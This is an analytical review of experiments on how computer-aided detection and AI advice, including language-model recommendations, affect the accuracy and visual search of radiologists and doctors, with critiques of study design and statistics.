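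Povyakalo and colleagues used the map to divide readers at an ability of 0.65 and cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then analyzed the raw decisions. With computer aid, the 44 readers below the ability cutoff had a sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers that was higher by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the 6 readers above the cutoff, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). This fall was nine times as large as the rise but covered far fewer decisions, so the 44 readers gained about 32 detections in total and the 6 best readers lost about 13.

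The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They drew the dividing lines between groups where the map showed harm turning into benefit, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat, and the confidence intervals do not account for this choice. Taylor and colleagues had also looked for a difference between more and less able readers and found no evidence of one.

Regression to the mean is another concern. People who score unusually well on a test have probably had some luck, and tend to score lower the next time. The six best readers were chosen by their unaided readings, which also served as the baseline for judging CAD, so some decline was likely even if the software had no effect. They found 40% of the harder cancers unaided and about 26% with CAD, below the 29% that the other 44 readers found unaided. With only 89 such decisions, chance could easily have put the best readers below the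 others, which would be a strange effect for an aid to have.

Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08), so selecting readers by ability score should not have favored those whose unaided sensitivity was high by chance. This is not very reassuring, because a p-value of 0.08 does not establish that there is no correlation, and sensitivity is part of the ability score by definition.

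A lucky unaided session can both put a reader in the top group and inflate the baseline for comparison with CAD. In their 2008 lesion analysis, Alberdi and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging each reader's ability and each lesion's difficulty over the sessions with and without CAD. They still found that the best 10–20% of readers did significantly worse with CAD on lesions of medium difficulty.

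But the software had correctly marked those cancers, so a reader who dismissed one cannot have been relying on the absence of a mark. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distract the best readers, or that after seeing so many false marks, these readers start to treat a mark on a faintly suspicious feature as a reason to dismiss it. The 15 harder cancers in the 2013 analysis do not settle the question, because the software missed 11 of them and marked 4. So there is some evidence that CAD did the best readers more harm than good, but not that they became less vigilant.

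### How many lesions the software must mark

An American experiment by Taplin and colleagues (2006) found a clearer loss on unmarked lesions. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes the design. Nineteen radiologists read 341 screening mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. A third of the women stayed free of cancer for two years, a third developed it within the first year, and a third developed it in the second.

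For cancers that appeared within a year, sensitivity on lesions that the software marked was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. On visible lesions that the software left unmarked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1% with CAD. The contrast between marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant, and the pattern was similar for cancers that appeared later. Overall sensitivity changed little (63.2% without CAD and 62.0% with it), while specificity improved slightly. Every radiologist read in both conditions, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain the result, though they might explain that of the 2004 experiment.

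These figures give a break-even point when put into the formula that splits sensitivity into marked and missed cancers. If the software marks a share c of the lesions, the gain is 0.4c and the loss is 7.3(1 − c). The two are equal when c is 7.3 ÷ 7.7, or about 95%, so an aid that marked fewer than 19 lesions in 20 would lower these radiologists' sensitivity.

The Taylor trial gives much lower break-even points.

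| | Change on marked | Change on missed | Break-even share | Share actually marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor trial, all cancers | +1.6 points | −2.3 points | 60% | 75% |
| Taylor trial, features of less obvious cancers | +2.0 points | −3.7 points | 65% | 59% |
| Taplin and colleagues | +0.4 points | −7.3 points | 95% | about 60% |

For Taplin and colleagues, the share of lesions the software marked is a rough estimate worked back from the overall sensitivities. If the share was about 60%, the changes in sensitivity for marked and unmarked lesions should have lowered overall sensitivity by nearly 3 points, but the reported fall is 1.2. The overall figures are evidently not simple averages of the figures for the two groups.

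The break-even share of 95% is also unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the gain of 0.4 points, which is too small to measure precisely with 19 radiologists. If the true gain were 2 points, as in the lesion analysis of the Taylor data, the break-even share would drop to about 78%.

All three rows show a small gain on lesions the software marked and a larger loss on those it missed. At the 90% sensitivity reported for R2 ImageChecker, the net change would range from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so the rows differ on whether the software available at the time had a net benefit. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a loss of 0.4 points is one additional missed cancer in about 50,000 women screened. The effect on an individual unmarked lesion can be substantial even though the effect on the screening programme is too small for any of these experiments to detect.

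### Poor marks, ignored marks and extra recalls

Zheng, Ganott and colleagues had already varied the quality of the marks in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments* (2001). Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks, which covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and included either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. With the most accurate marks, the radiologists performed better than they did unaided. As the marks became less accurate, their performance fell and they overlooked more of the unmarked abnormalities. Because the same radiologists read under every condition, this is good evidence that poor marks can cause misses. It also suggests that false marks contribute to those misses, whereas in Alberdi's set the software had mainly failed by missing cancers.

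Other experiments found that CAD had very little effect. One tested two commercial systems on images from DMIST, a large trial of digital mammography. With each, the average area under the ROC curve went from 0.71 to 0.72, which was not a significant change. Yee reports in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* that few of the radiologists became more sensitive, although their unaided readings had left room for improvement. They rarely changed a decision after seeing the software's marks.

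An experiment that shows radiologists the software's marks after they finish an unaided reading is good at measuring whether they use the marks, but worse at detecting harm. If radiologists search less carefully because they know the marks are coming, their unaided reading also gets worse, and comparing the two readings shows no loss. Taplin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the two readings six months apart.

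Nishikawa and colleagues (2012) measured how many correct CAD marks radiologists ignore, in an experiment that Health Imaging's *AJR* summarises. Eight radiologists read 300 cases, including 66 with cancers that had been missed in the clinic but were visible in hindsight. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 55% to 61%, and the average number of women recalled rose from 76 to 86. On average, the marks helped each radiologist find 3.75 more malignant lesions, but each ignored another 9.25 that the software had correctly marked, so they dismissed 71% of the marks that could have corrected a miss. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer of these marks and benefited more from CAD.

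Nishikawa and colleagues attribute radiologists' disregard of useful marks to the many false marks and the rarity of useful ones. If radiologists act on only a third of the useful marks, it may take several thousand screening mammograms for the software to show a benefit. The cancers in their set had also all been missed before. Using missed cancers is a sensible way to look for a benefit, but it leaves out the cancers that radiologists ordinarily find, which they could miss by relying on the software.

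Extra recalls make some of the apparent benefits hard to interpret. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases that included 31 interval cancers. The software marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31, but the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these 31 cases with CAD, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled healthy women 23.9% of the time with CAD, up from 16.9%, and all 19 had a higher recall rate with it. In the simple ROC model, an unaided reader who recalled 23.9% of healthy women would have found about 41.5% of the cancers. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from recalling more women, without the software helping radiologists tell which ones had cancer.

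*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* reported a gain in sensitivity of about 3 percentage points, both for seven breast radiologists (81.1% to 84.3%) and for 13 residents (75.4% to 78.0%). Taylor and colleagues saw a similar gain in their second experiment.

The experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Those using cancers that people had missed found small gains, while those that analysed the software's misses separately found losses on those cancers. Neither kind of test set had the mix of cancers found in routine screening, so neither can show the net effect in practice.

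### What a reader study cannot show

These experiments differ from screening in ways other than the high share of cancers in their test sets. Readers in the Taylor trial worked from a single set of films. In a clinic, they would usually also have the woman's earlier mammograms and her medical records, and could check a doubtful shadow against those before giving any weight to the fact that the software hadn't marked it. Readers in the trial also decided alone, whereas those in the English programme often discuss difficult cases. If both readers use the same software, they may both dismiss a cancer that it hasn't marked, and an experiment in which readers work alone can't measure how often that would happen.

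The British readers also had little practice with CAD, only a training session and then a few sets of cases. Taylor and colleagues thought that readers might make better use of the marks after longer practice, and that CAD could have effects in routine use that an experiment would not detect. Alberdi and colleagues observed that readers were already forming ideas during the trial about what the software would and would not mark, and reading with those ideas in mind. Years of daily use could make those ideas more accurate, but it could also lead readers to pass quickly over unmarked images, a habit that would not have had time to develop in an experiment this short.

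A recall decision also does not show whether a reader overlooked a cancer or saw it and dismissed it. When the researchers asked readers to think aloud, one said she would probably have let a case go without the software's mark but would now recall it, so at least some readers were using the software to judge lesions as well as to find them. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence in the trial or the two follow-up experiments that readers paid less attention to unmarked images. But they had only decisions, comments and video of people at work, which did not record where on the film readers looked.

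## Eye-tracking and visual search experiments

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where the reader looks, often taking 60 measurements a second. Software then identifies the fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers can measure how long the eyes take to reach a lesion (the time to first fixation) and how long they stay there. To estimate coverage, researchers draw a circle around each fixation and calculate the share of the image inside the circles.

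These measures separate missed lesions that the reader never looked at from those that the reader looked at but didn't report. Readers often look closely at a lesion and still miss it. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* cites a finding that radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than at places where they detect one. Coverage is a cruder measure because people take in some of an image through peripheral vision, so readers may have seen tissue outside the circles.

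The lesions that CAD misses matter most because researchers can use them to distinguish readers who stop searching early from readers who are reassured by the absence of a mark. Readers who stop early would look at fewer of these lesions than they would without CAD, while readers who are reassured would look at just as many.

### Searching less, with and without a cost

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 lay observers in two experiments. The observers looked for a letter T among Ls in simulated images whose mix of fine and coarse detail was similar to a mammogram's. Half worked unaided, and half had an artificial CAD system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other items.

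In the first experiment, the marks mainly helped observers find the target. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* reports that observers with CAD found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones, while unaided observers found 81%. With a gain of 16 points on marked targets and a loss of 25 on unmarked ones, CAD has to mark at least 61% of targets to raise sensitivity, almost the same break-even share as in the Taylor trial. This system marked 75%, so overall sensitivity should have been about 87%. Drew nonetheless told AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the benefit and harm roughly balanced. Extra false alarms, which sensitivity doesn't count, might explain the difference.

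In the second experiment, Drew and colleagues made the targets and the other items look more alike, so the marks mainly helped observers tell them apart. CAD now raised sensitivity only slightly and did not clearly increase misses of unmarked targets.

In both experiments, observers with CAD looked at a smaller share of the image, but this did not always lead to more misses, probably because people missed targets at different stages. When a target is hard to find but easy to recognise, observers miss it if they skip the part of the image that contains it. If the items are hard to tell apart, observers miss targets they have already looked at, and a wider search would not prevent this. Drew and colleagues suggest that CAD leads people to search empty space less thoroughly, which does no harm if the space really is empty. But the second experiment had only about a dozen people in each group,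 so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate increase in misses.

### Rare cancers and unmarked images

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, also tested lay people, but used real mammograms and made the cancers rare. They measured errors and response times, without an eye tracker. They pasted masses into normal mammograms, always where a person looking at them would easily see them. In each experiment, 24 people pressed one key if they saw a mass and another if they didn't.

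In the first experiment, participants looked for one particular cancer without CAD. In the second, a new group looked for the same cancer with a red box that simulated a CAD mark. The box enclosed 60% of the cancers, marked the wrong place on the images of another 20%, and was absent for the remaining 20%. The third and fourth experiments repeated the comparison with four possible cancers and four possible benign masses.

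| Share of cancers missed | One known cancer, on 50% of images | One known cancer, on 2% of images | Four possible cancers, on 25% of images | Four possible cancers, on 2% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.7% | 10.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Software, box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Software, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Software, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% |

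When participants searched for one known cancer that rarely appeared, those with the software missed 25.8% of the cancers it left unmarked. Participants who never had the software missed 10.2%, a significant difference. Across all the cancers, the group with the software missed 11.5%, so the software's boxes brought no overall benefit.

Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance on CAD, but the misses may be the usual effect of making a target rarer. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% of the images shown to the group without software. Participants using CAD therefore had good reason to hurry past images without a box. They cleared the healthy ones in an average of 0.67 seconds, while the group without software took 0.93 seconds to clear a healthy image. Boredom or practice could also have contributed, because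 the group with software viewed 5,000 images in the rare condition and the other group only 1,000.

With four possible cancers, the software seemed to reduce misses more. Participants missed about 10% of the rare cancers with it and 20% without it, but they also reported a mass on 36% of the healthy images, up from 13%. In the simple ROC model, people without software who accepted that many false alarms would have missed only 5 or 6% of the cancers. By this rough calculation, the boxes made participants more willing to report a mass but no better at telling which images had one.

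The boxes also affected how participants judged masses they had already reported. After each report, they had to say whether the mass was cancerous or benign. They classified 74% of the cancers correctly when there was no box and 60% when the box was in the wrong place, a difference that failing to look at the mass can't easily explain.

### Radiologists using current AI

Radiologists have learned where to look and what to ignore, so they may not respond to marks as lay people do. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They first read the set unaided. At least 52 days later, they read it again with the AI system Transpara, which showed an overall risk category as soon as they opened a case and marks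 when they clicked a button.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

Only the changes in the area under the curve, the coverage and the time on the lesion were statistically significant. Coverage was low in both conditions partly because the radiologists used a large monitor that displayed four images at once.

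In her doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) reports that 10 of the 12 radiologists covered less of the breast with AI. They did most of their searching before they clicked to see the AI's marks, covering 7.5% of the breast beforehand and 4.7% afterwards. With AI, they spent 5 seconds less on cases in the low-risk category and about 10 seconds more on those in the medium-high category, so they may have decided how hard to look from the category alone.

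The thesis also sorts the missed cancers by gaze, with looks of up to one second counted as recognition errors and longer ones as decision errors. Its percentages work out at roughly these numbers of readings:

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes never reached the cancer | 21 | 10 |
| Brief look | 50 | 24 |
| Long look, then dismissed | 94 | 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

Misses of every kind became less common with computer-aided detection, though the change in the proportion of each kind could be due to chance. Without it, only about one miss in eight occurred because the reader failed to look at the lesion. In this respect, expert mammography is closer to Drew's second experiment than to the first, so narrowing the search puts fewer detections at risk.

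This is good evidence about cancers that the AI detects, but the set contained almost no others. The AI put none of the 75 cancers in its low-risk category and only four in the intermediate one. Sensitivity on those four fell from 22 of 48 readings unaided to 19 with AI. One invasive cancer accounts for the whole decline, because eight radiologists recalled the woman unaided and only four did with AI. A single case can't establish a pattern, but omission errors should appear in cases like this one.

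In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose their cases to include many that the software had failed on. Ten readers from the English screening programme read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. In the 14 cases where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' fixation rate fell by only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, while detection fell by nearly half. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks, and at that pace the difference is less than one fixation per case. Unless the lost fixations were the ones that would have landed on the cancer, most of the harm probably came from how readers judged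 what they saw.

Taib and colleagues also found slightly shorter fixations with AI (0.54 seconds, versus 0.56 without it). Their abstract links this to healthy cases with false marks, while AuntMinnie links it to missed cancers, but the difference is too small to matter much either way. Their fixation rate also calls for caution. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, experts reading dental X-rays made about 2.2 fixations per second, nearly five times the rate in Taib's study, so the two studies presumably counted fixations differently. In the dental study, AI did not significantly change the number of fixations on the X-ray itself, although the experts spent more time looking at the software's interface.

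### The order of the readings

In chest X-rays, by contrast, marks seemed to increase how much of the lungs radiologists looked at. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes on the images themselves to simulate software with 80% sensitivity and specificity. They analysed gaze only for the 96 lesions with a correct box. With the boxes, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. Coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points, and reading took 4.9 seconds longer.

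Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of marks depends on the type of image and the task. Reading order is another possible explanation. Their radiologists read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, whereas in the two mammography studies the unaided reading came first. In all three studies, clinicians looked around less the second time they read the same images, possibly because they partly remembered the cases or had become used to the test. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that some memory of the images could have influenced their results. Their radiologists may also have remembered the cases from the earlier study that supplied the unaided readings, in which they had read the same cases in several different orders.

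The order of the readings can't explain the longer looks at lesions, because radiologists looked longer when the marks were present, whether the marked reading came first or second. Order can't explain Drew's result either, because separate groups worked with and without CAD. So it is fairly safe to say that marks hold radiologists' attention on the marked lesions. It is still uncertain whether marks make radiologists search less of the rest of the image.

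The three chest radiologists also responded differently to missing boxes. On 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box, one radiologist found eight lesions unaided but only two with the software. The other two together went from 12 to 15 out of 24. The first radiologist was also the fastest reader, and correctly cleared 98% of healthy X-rays without a box when using the software, up from 65%. This radiologist seems to have taken the absence of a box to mean there was no lesion. Across all three, detections fell from 20 to 17, but that total doesn't show that one radiologist accounted for the entire fall.

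### Looking during colonoscopy

Eye-tracking research on bowel imaging began with still or reconstructed images. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of CT colonography, in which readers look for polyps on a scan. CAD drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on the scans, much as the boxes did in the chest X-ray study.

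In a live colonoscopy, an eye tracker records only part of the search, because the doctor also steers the camera and a polyp behind a fold never appears on the screen. A doctor who relied on the software might withdraw the camera less carefully, and eye-movement recordings alone could miss this. Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, reviewed 19 papers and found that certain gaze patterns are associated with higher polyp detection, but this correlation doesn't show that CAD changes those patterns. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* cites a meta-analysis of everyday practice in which CAD did not raise the adenoma detection rate, and suggests that detection depends partly on skills the software can't replace.

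Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, separated polyps that people never looked at from polyps they looked at but didn't recognise. This is the right distinction for testing CAD, but the participants were seven trainees and four medical students looking at images of 25 polyps, so the experiment can't show how an experienced endoscopist's search changes when the software is on.

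### Efficient or careless

Gommers and colleagues describe the radiologists' narrower search as more efficient. They point out that experienced radiologists generally cover less of an image than beginners and still perform better. Skipping tissue that holds nothing suspicious does not make a reader less accurate. An earlier CAD experiment by Klein and colleagues also found better performance with fewer eye movements.

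The Dutch results only partly support this. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* associates efficient search with reaching the relevant area sooner and spending less time on the whole image, and the radiologists did neither. With AI, they were more accurate in about the same time, but the AI could have caused that without improving how they searched. Its own area under the curve was 0.99, higher than theirs with its help, so following its advice more often would have improved their scores.

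A study could tell whether a narrower search is harmful by comparing readings with and without the aid on visible cancers that the software failed to mark. It would measure the share of these cancers that readers look at and the share they recall. Coverage alone is not enough, because it falls whether readers skip healthy tissue or a cancer. If coverage falls but both shares stay the same, the search has become more efficient. If both shares fall, the narrower search is doing harm. If readers look at as many of these cancers as before but recall fewer, the fault lies in their judgement, and telling them to search more thoroughly would not help much. Half the readers would need to start with the aid and half without it, so that familiarity with the images isn't mistaken for an effect of the software.

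A set like the one Taib and colleagues used would be large enough to distinguish these explanations. If ten readers each read 14 missed cancers, there are 140 readings, and a 32-point fall in sensitivity means about 45 more misses. If less searching caused all of them, an eye tracker should record about 45 more readings in which the reader never looked at the cancer.

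## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Real software makes few errors, often on hard cases, so it can be difficult to tell how much its advice contributed to clinicians' mistakes. Some researchers therefore write the advice themselves. They tell clinicians that it comes from an AI, keep most of it correct and plant errors in cases they have chosen. This lets them measure commission errors as well as misses, but the results depend on how often they make the supposed AI wrong and how obvious they make its mistakes.

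### Planted ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious. Each image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

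| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists agreed with about 80% of the correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they were right at most 20% of the time. This is what we would expect if they followed about 80% of the suggestions, whether or not they were correct. The very experienced radiologists followed at most 55% of the wrong suggestions.

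The experiment had no unaided arm, so it can't show how many of these ratings the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the study with strong internal validity because it compares each radiologist with themselves. But each radiologist saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, that would explain some of the 60-point fall, possibly a good part of it but probably not all.

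A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with breast-imaging residents, treats categories 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean the finding is benign, and does the same with 4 and 5. It also counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even though some residents would have chosen that answer without the AI.

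### The same cases with and without advice

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include unaided reading. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked unaided in the first session and saw a label of "normal" or "abnormal" for each patient in the other three. The researchers chose the labels, wrongly marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. They dropped one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

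The remaining five missed the four mislabelled cancers 2.7% of the time unaided. With the wrong label, they missed them 33.0% of the time when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and 26.7% when they believed it would be deleted. In the last session, where boxes also outlined the suspicious area on images labelled abnormal, the five missed the cancers 20.7% of the time. For the eight mislabelled healthy patients, they asked for an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time unaided and between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time with the wrong label.

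Four cancers and five radiologists give only 20 readings per session, and the unaided session always came first. But the radiologists did better with the labels than without them on correctly labelled cases, so boredom or tiredness in the later sessions is a poor explanation for the extra errors. The rise in misses of up to 30 points is larger than the 25-point gap that Alberdi and colleagues found on unmarked mammograms in 2004, a figure that includes cancers experts later judged invisible. The difference may arise because the word "normal" is much clearer than a missing mark.

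The largest of these trials with an unaided baseline was outside radiology. Jabbour and colleagues recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and 457 of them completed at least one case. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first diagnosed two patients unaided, then six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a systematically biased model, one whose errors follow a pattern. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images meant to show what the model had based its prediction on.

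| | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

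Without explanations, the loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the standard one. If a hospital's AI behaved like the biased model for a share f of its patients and like the standard one for the rest, the gains and losses would cancel out when 2.9 × (1 − f) = 11.3 × f, or at about 20% of patients. That is a fairly generous allowance for error, but the calculation doesn't show which patients would be affected.

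### Doctors given flawed advice by language models

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can generate a fluent argument for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 to test what happens when that argument is wrong. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the doctors were offered the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which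 group a doctor was in.

Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

Those averages cover all six cases, but the model's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the average, or 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

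However, every doctor in the trial used AI. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the 18-point difference comes from help that the other group didn't get. Doctors with only textbooks might have scored 85% or 75%. If they had scored 75%, the flawed advice would have done no net harm over the six cases. The trial is good evidence that doctors with some training in AI still follow bad recommendations, but it doesn't show whether doctors would be better off without the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors and planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but it compared advice with and without a warning system, so it also had no group working without AI.

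Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, kept the errors that a language model made on its own. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After committing to an answer, they saw the model's answer, which cited passages it had looked up in guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers would be wrong.

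Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are detailed enough to split the 736 decisions by whether the model was right.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Doctor right at first | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| Doctor right after seeing the model's answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

On questions the model got wrong, the doctors' accuracy fell by 18 points. This is a smaller fall than in most experiments where researchers planted the errors, partly because the doctors would have got nearly half of these questions wrong without the model, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Across all questions, the doctors changed 23 correct answers to incorrect ones, but in six of those cases the model's answer was correct, so they can't have been copying it.

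The doctors also made more errors by ignoring the model than by trusting it. They stayed wrong in 61 cases when the model was right, and gave up 17 correct answers when it was wrong. Copying the model every time would have scored 87.5%, higher than the doctors scored with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) with a similar result. AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors using the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

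The citations seem to have made it harder for doctors to tell good answers from bad. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who judged that none of the citations supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. But the researchers did not vary the citations at random, and the doctors rated them after seeing the model's answer, so some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because they already found the answer persuasive.

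This experiment can't show whether the doctors thought less hard because they expected help. The mammography experiments that showed the marks only after an unaided reading have the same limitation. Some answers might also have improved just because the doctors reconsidered them, and no group reconsidered without the model for comparison.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) also found that doctors' answers tended to stay the same or get worse after a biased response from a model, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The odds ratio was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so there was probably an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

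### Too much weight or too little

Economists studying the same behaviour have reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probability of disease. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) gives the number of radiologists as 227. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI didn't have did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

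The second mistake is easier to follow with numbers. In simplified form, a reader combines evidence like this:

log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + own evidence + w × AI's evidence

A reader should give the AI's evidence full weight only if it is independent of the reader's own. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, raising the chance of disease to 17%. The AI's result also multiplies the odds by 4, but it is based on the same shadow. If it is based on nothing else, the chance is still 17%. A radiologist who treats the two as separate pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by 16 and arrives at 46%. Extra information can never make a perfectly rational reader's decisions worse on average, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains how this guarantee fails when people ignore the overlap between the AI's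 evidence and their own.

The same person can underweight an AI's advice and also show automation bias, because researchers measure the two against different standards. Agarwal and colleagues compare radiologists with someone who uses the AI's prediction as well as possible. The planted-error experiments compare readers with someone who ignores wrong advice, which no one can do reliably without knowing which advice is wrong. Any reader who gives the AI's advice some weight (a w above zero) will sometimes be led into an error. The doctors in Chanda's experiment showed both tendencies, rejecting a third of the model's useful corrections and giving up some correct answers.

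The form of the advice probably matters too. Radiologists in Agarwal's study saw a probability, while those in Dratsch's saw a category they could copy. Dratsch's radiologists had also first seen ten examples in which copying would have been right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, reports that participants gave an AI more weight when they thought it was accurate and less when they were confident in their own view.

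The word "automation" in "automation bias" may also be misleading. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, describe a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Clinicians were less accurate when the advice was wrong, however it was labeled. At least some of what researchers call automation bias is therefore the ordinary influence of a second opinion, which could also come from a mistaken colleague.

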